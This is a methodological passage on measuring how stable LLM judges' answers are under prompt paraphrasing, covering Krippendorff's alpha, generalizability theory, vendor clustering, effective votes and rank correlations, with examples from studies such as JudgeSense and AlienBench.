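All these intervals show how much alpha might vary with other items, but not with other wordings. If the ten-statement table had 10,000 statements in the same proportions, the interval for alpha would be less than 0.03 wide. But alpha would still be 0.78 for wordings A and B, 0.60 for B and C, and 0.39 for A and C. A researcher who had written only A and B would report a narrow interval around 0.78, but with C instead of B, the interval would have been around 0.39.

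Whether this is a problem depends on the study's purpose. If a company will only ever use three approved versions of an instruction, the wordings are a fixed set, like the templates in JudgeSense, and an interval over items is enough.

If the wordings are meant to represent all the ways a researcher might phrase the task, three is a very small sample. The model answers yes to 70% of the statements under wording A, 60% under B and 40% under C. Even if these percentages came from an unlimited number of statements, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average over all such wordings would run from 19% to 95%. With ten wordings that had the same average and spread, it would run from about 46% to 68%.

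That calculation assumes that the wordings are a random sample, which is rarely true of wordings that researchers write themselves. A paraphrasing program samples at random, but only from the paraphrases it tends to produce at a particular setting. A result based on PEGASUS at a low temperature applies to other paraphrases from PEGASUS at that temperature, but may not apply to wordings another research group would choose. The number of paraphrases still matters. The usage example for the promptstability package uses three at each temperature, which is enough to demonstrate the software but few for a study.

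### Reporting the spread over wordings

With few wordings, it is clearer to show the results for each one than to calculate an interval. For three wordings, a small table is enough:

| Wording left out | Raw agreement of the other two | Alpha of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.79 |

Leaving out one wording at a time is more informative with larger sets of wordings. Suppose that, among ten wordings, each pair of the first nine matches on 95% of items, but the tenth matches each of the others on only 70%. The average over all 45 pairs is 90%. Leaving out the tenth wording raises it to 95%, while leaving out any other lowers it to 89%. The researcher can then read the tenth wording to see whether it means something different. If it doesn't, the researcher should keep it in the results, because removing it only for its low agreement would make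 the model look more stable than it is.

Recomputing agreement with one wording left out isolates that wording's effect only if every wording covers the same items. In JudgeSense, each item has just two of the five wordings, so leaving out one wording also removes about 40% of the items. Any change in agreement could come from the missing wording or the missing items.

Writing or generating a second set of wordings and repeating the study on the same items is a better test than bootstrapping over the original wordings. With three wordings, 78% of bootstrap resamples contain at least one wording twice, and a wording always agrees with its own copy, which inflates agreement. Barrie and colleagues do something similar to the better test when they generate ten new paraphrases at each temperature. On some tasks, alpha rose and fell sharply between low temperatures, which suggests that it depended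 on which ten paraphrases the program produced.

### What a 2% subsample can recover

Testing many wordings multiplies the cost of a study, so Barrie and colleagues checked whether fewer annotations would be enough. They recalculated alpha across wordings on random subsamples of 2% to 75% of their filtered data. Even with 2%, they recovered the basic trends for most data sets. At that size, the annotations for all twelve tasks would cost about $3 instead of $158.

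Two percent is between 1,648 and 8,247 annotations per task, spread over 25 paraphrasing temperatures. That leaves at most about 66 to 330 annotations at each temperature, or the equivalent of 7 to 33 complete items with ten wordings each. If the researchers sampled single annotations instead of whole items, many would be the only sampled answer to their item and could not contribute to alpha.

Because a trend draws on all 25 temperatures, random errors at individual temperatures will not hide a steep fall in alpha as the paraphrases get worse. The value at any one temperature is much less certain, so a subsample of this size is suitable for a pilot study, for example to find out whether a prompt fails under close paraphrases. It cannot establish that alpha is above 0.8 at a given temperature or that one prompt is slightly more stable than another.

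The finding holds for most of the data sets, but a researcher cannot know in advance whether it will hold for a new one. Tasks with a rare label are a particular risk, since a subsample of ten items may not contain that label. The researchers drew the subsamples from data they had already filtered, so the results do not show how many malformed answers a researcher would have to discard in a small pilot.

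## What can be concluded when only a few models are compared?

If a researcher tested two models under three wordings and computed a single alpha with all six sets of answers as raters, the result would mix agreement across paraphrases with agreement between the models.

### Pooling models with wordings

Suppose two models judge ten statements under three wordings, and neither changes an answer between wordings, so each model's alpha across the wordings is 1. Both models answer yes to four statements and no to three. On the other three, the first model answers yes and the second answers no.

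The six rows form 15 pairs. Six pairs come from the same model and match on every statement, while nine come from different models and differ on three statements in ten. The pooled disagreement is therefore

Dₒ = (6 × 0 + 9 × 0.3)/15 = 0.18

The 60 answers contain 33 yeses and 27 noes, so Dₑ is 0.503 and the pooled alpha is 1 − 0.18/0.503 = 0.64. A reader who took this value as a measure of paraphrase agreement would wrongly conclude that the models are sensitive to wording.

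Suppose instead that both models give the answers in the ten-statement table. They agree with each other under every wording, but each changes its answers to three statements when the wording changes.

| | Stable models that disagree | Identical models that react to wording |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha across wordings, for each model | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Alpha between models, for each wording | 0.42 | 1.00 |
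| Pooled alpha | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The pooled alpha is higher for the models that change their answers than for the two stable models. It also depends on how many wordings the researcher tries. For the stable models, it rises from 0.42 with one wording to 0.64 with three and 0.68 with ten, because each new wording adds pairs of answers from the same model, which always match.

The simplest remedy is to report the first two rows of the table separately, giving one alpha for each model across wordings and one for each wording across models.

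### Generalizability theory

A researcher who wants a single analysis can use generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. It treats each answer as a sum of contributions from the item, the wording, the model, their combinations and random variation, then estimates how much each contributes to the variance. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the two examples give these shares:

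| Source of variance | Stable models that disagree | Identical models that react to wording |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 47% | 63% |
| Model | 12% | 0% |
| Item and model combined | 41% | 0% |
| Wording | 0% | 5% |
| Item and wording combined | 0% | 32% |

The model's share is 12% because one model answers yes more often than the other. The combination of item and model accounts for another 41% because the models also answer yes to different statements. In the other example, the wordings differ a little in strictness (5%), but mostly they change the answers to particular statements (32%).

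Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the theory to language models. Once a researcher has the variance components, they can predict the precision of other designs. For one model, *N* items and *V* wordings, the variance of the average score is roughly

item/*N* + wording/*V* + (item and wording combined, plus noise)/(*N* × *V*)

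Adding statements does not shrink the middle term. If the components from the ten-statement table were correct, the standard error of the share of yes answers would be 0.16 with ten statements and three wordings, 0.07 with 1,000 statements and three wordings, and 0.04 with 1,000 statements and ten wordings.

Messing tested three judges on 141 replies from a safety benchmark, under five wordings. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average result, and wording for less than 0.5%. But the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. Rewording apparently shifted the judges by different amounts or in different directions, so the effects largely cancelled in the average. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also treats prompts and models as separate sources of variance, but counts the prompt's interactions with the model as part of the prompt's effect.

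These percentages also describe the average over all the replies, not how many verdicts changed.

### How much data the analysis needs

Separating all the components requires every model to judge every item under every wording. The analysis would not work on JudgeSense, where each item has only two of the five wordings. It also requires repeated runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that with only one run, random variation cannot be separated from the combined effect of all the factors.

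Three models give only three values for estimating how much models vary, no matter how many items each one judges. If the models were a random sample from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation would run from about half the estimate to more than six times the estimate. With five models it would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and with 25 models from 0.8 to 1.4 times.

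The same limit applies when a study uses only a few wordings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) estimates the effect of wording from three phrasings. In 200 simulated studies with this design, the estimates were right on average, but a single study's estimate could be far off.

For yes/no answers, the shares of variance also depend on the statistical model. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Messing found that wording and its combinations accounted for a small share in both analyses, 2.7% with plain averages and 6.1% with a model designed for right-or-wrong answers.

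Messing treats items and wordings as samples from larger populations, but treats models as fixed because researchers usually choose them on purpose. Drawing conclusions about models in general also requires assuming that the tested models represent the rest.

### A withdrawn claim about judges

An earlier version of JudgeSense tested three judges, all from Anthropic. On three tasks, the gaps between the most and least sensitive judges were 0.014, 0.044 and 0.122. Each judge's sensitivity varied more from task to task, by 0.124 to 0.162. Bellibatlu and colleagues concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge.

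With 25 judges, the gap between judges was 0.270 on coherence and 0.122 to 0.131 on the other tasks. The median gap between tasks for a single judge was 0.146. The researchers withdrew the claim, explaining that their original comparison had measured how similar three models from one family were.

They were right to withdraw it, but the new comparison does not show that judge and task matter equally, because the gap between the highest and lowest values tends to grow with the number of values, and there are about 20 judges per task but only four tasks. Standard deviations avoid this problem. In the published results, the standard deviation between judges is about 0.08 on coherence and 0.03 to 0.04 on the other tasks. Between tasks, it is about 0.07 for a typical judge. So the task may matter more after all, although much of the difference between tasks comes from coherence's five-point scale.

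### Clustering by vendor

The 25 judges come from eight vendors, and seven of them are Qwen models from Alibaba. If something in Alibaba's training makes its models sensitive to wording, all seven may show it, but an ordinary standard error would treat them as seven independent observations. A *cluster-robust* standard error adds up each vendor's deviations from the average and then squares the total, so it grows when a vendor's models deviate in the same direction.

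Clustering made the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. The table shows the results for the difference between paraphrase and rerun agreement, with the researchers' threshold of 0.02 for practical importance:

| Task | Average difference | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Larger than 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | −0.181 | 0.019 | 0.026 | Yes |
| Factuality | −0.057 | 0.008 | 0.012 | Yes |
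| Preference | −0.045 | 0.008 | 0.012 | Not established |
| Relevance | −0.034 | 0.006 | 0.010 | Not established |

All four tasks passed the threshold with ordinary standard errors. With clustered standard errors, the preference task narrowly missed it, with a *p*-value of 0.042 before the correction for testing four tasks and about 0.083 after it.

Vendor is only a rough guide to similarity. On coherence, the differences for the three Anthropic judges ranged from −0.162 to −0.206, but those for Google's three ranged from −0.062 to −0.298, most of the range across all vendors.

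### Nine judges and two votes

To support clustering, Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) that nine judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information. The judges came from seven model families and labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the most common label among 100 human annotators.

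The correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391 on average. For *k* judges with an average error correlation of *r*, the effective number of votes is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The average error rate of the nine judges is about as uncertain as that of two judges whose errors are unrelated. With the same correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges (1/0.391). All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

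Other panels give similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured shared errors on pairs of replies where the better reply was known. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured shared errors among judges of product labels.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
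| Hossain and colleagues, leading models from three companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The ten judges in the second row are five models, each with two styles of prompt, so this panel also pools models with prompts. Hossain and colleagues show how this pooling can affect a conclusion. They drew samples of 100 pairs of replies from one category of questions and tested whether the judges significantly favoured the better replies. The result was significant in 79% of samples when they treated the judges' votes as about 1,000 independent observations, and in 52% when they used one observation per pair.

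Kohli's estimate measures how much judges share errors, not how sensitive they are to wording, so it supports the clustering only by analogy. Two judges could make mistakes on the same items and still react differently to a paraphrase. When Kohli reworded the prompt, the effective number of votes was almost unchanged, at 2.17. The judges therefore still shared their errors, but each judge may have changed some of its answers.

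The analogy also suggests that clustering by vendor may not account for all the dependence between models. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company (about 0.44) than between models from different companies (0.39). The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* found a larger difference, 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. If sensitivity to wording is also similar across companies, eight vendors provide less evidence than eight independent sources would.

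### Alpha of 0.77 without consensus

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) measured agreement between models for Lenz, a fact-checking company. Five models rated 1,000 claims from the company's users as True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False. All five gave usable answers for 997 claims. On those claims, ordinal alpha was 0.77, but the models did not reach consensus on 63%.

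Both figures describe the same answers. "Consensus" here means that all the models agreed. At least three models agreed on 89% of claims, and two models gave the same verdict 64% of the time on average. The verdicts furthest apart differed by one category on 40% of claims and by two or more on 23%.

Ordinal alpha counts disagreements between nearby verdicts less than disagreements between distant ones. A disagreement between Mostly True and Mixed counts about 3% as much as one between True and False. A disagreement between True and Mostly True counts 25% as much, because nearly half of all verdicts were True. With the nominal distance, which counts all disagreements equally, the published figures imply an alpha of only about 0.47.

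This alpha measures agreement between five raters given the same wording, not agreement across paraphrases. It also doesn't isolate differences between the models, because each model searched the web separately, may have found different pages, and judged each claim only once. Claude Fable 5 gave no valid answer to 145 claims, so Jordanov and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 for those, which means one of the five raters combines two models.

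Agreement between judges can vary widely from one run to another. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) asked three judges to choose the best of several replies and repeated the test 100 times. Agreement ranged from 0.167 to 1.00, although half of the values fell between 0.395 and 0.469.

### Rankings of a few models

When a study ranks models, a reader may care less about individual answers than about whether another wording would change the order. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

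1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks under the two wordings. With few models, this measure is very coarse:

| Models | Possible orders | Correlation if two neighbours swap places | Chance that two random orders match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 17% |
| 4 | 24 | 0.80 | 4% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.90 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.99 | less than 0.0001% |

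With five models, the rank correlation can change only in steps of 0.1, and two random rankings have a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. A drop from 1 to 0.9 may mean only that two models with nearly equal scores swapped places.

*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) tested whether ten models kept the same ranking when the request was paraphrased. The models described creatures from another planet, and three judges counted how many of ten features, such as symmetry and movement, differed from those of animals on Earth. The original request and five paraphrases gave 15 pairs of wordings. Rank correlations for these pairs ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Only one pair reached 0.9, the standard set in advance.

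The top of the ranking was fairly stable. Ministral 3 came first under four wordings and second under the other two, but Qwen3.8 fell from fourth place under the original request to ninth under a paraphrase that began with "Envision".

The lowest correlation, 0.58, also depends heavily on which models are included. For the same two wordings, it would have been 0.8 with only the five proprietary models and 0.3 with only the five open ones.

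Rank correlation can remain high even when scores change a lot. A paraphrase that asked for "an organism" instead of "a creature" raised the scores of all ten models, by an average of 2.4 points out of 10, but its rank correlation with the original prompt was still 0.88.

Some changes in rank were probably due to chance, because each model wrote only ten descriptions per paraphrase. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen acknowledge this but do not report how much the ranks change when the same prompt is rerun. They could estimate this by dividing the 30 descriptions each model wrote for the original request into three sets of ten and comparing the rankings.

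### Claims that three to five models can support

A study of three to five models can describe those models in the versions and settings it tested. It can also disprove a universal claim. One model that changes many answers is enough to show that current models are not all stable under rewording.

An average over so few models is much less informative. For example, the Jaccard overlaps for Riasat's three models ranged from 0.08 to 1.00. Their average, 0.61, does not describe any of the three well and is a poor prediction for a fourth.

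Finding no problem in a few models is also weak evidence about the rest. If five models drawn independently at random are all stable, up to 45% of all models could still be unstable, at 95% confidence. With three models, the limit is 63%. The uncertainty is greater if the tested models resemble one another.

A larger set of models helps, but it is still not a random sample. JudgeSense has 25 judges, most of them small or mid-sized and none from OpenAI. An effect that appears in models from several vendors is more likely to appear in others, but we cannot infer from this study how large it will be there.

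Claims about why some models are more stable need even more care. JudgeSense includes three Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On relevance, rewording lowered their agreement by 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036 respectively, so the largest model was not the most stable. This is evidence that larger models are not always more stable, but three models from one family are too few to rule out a general trend toward stability with size.
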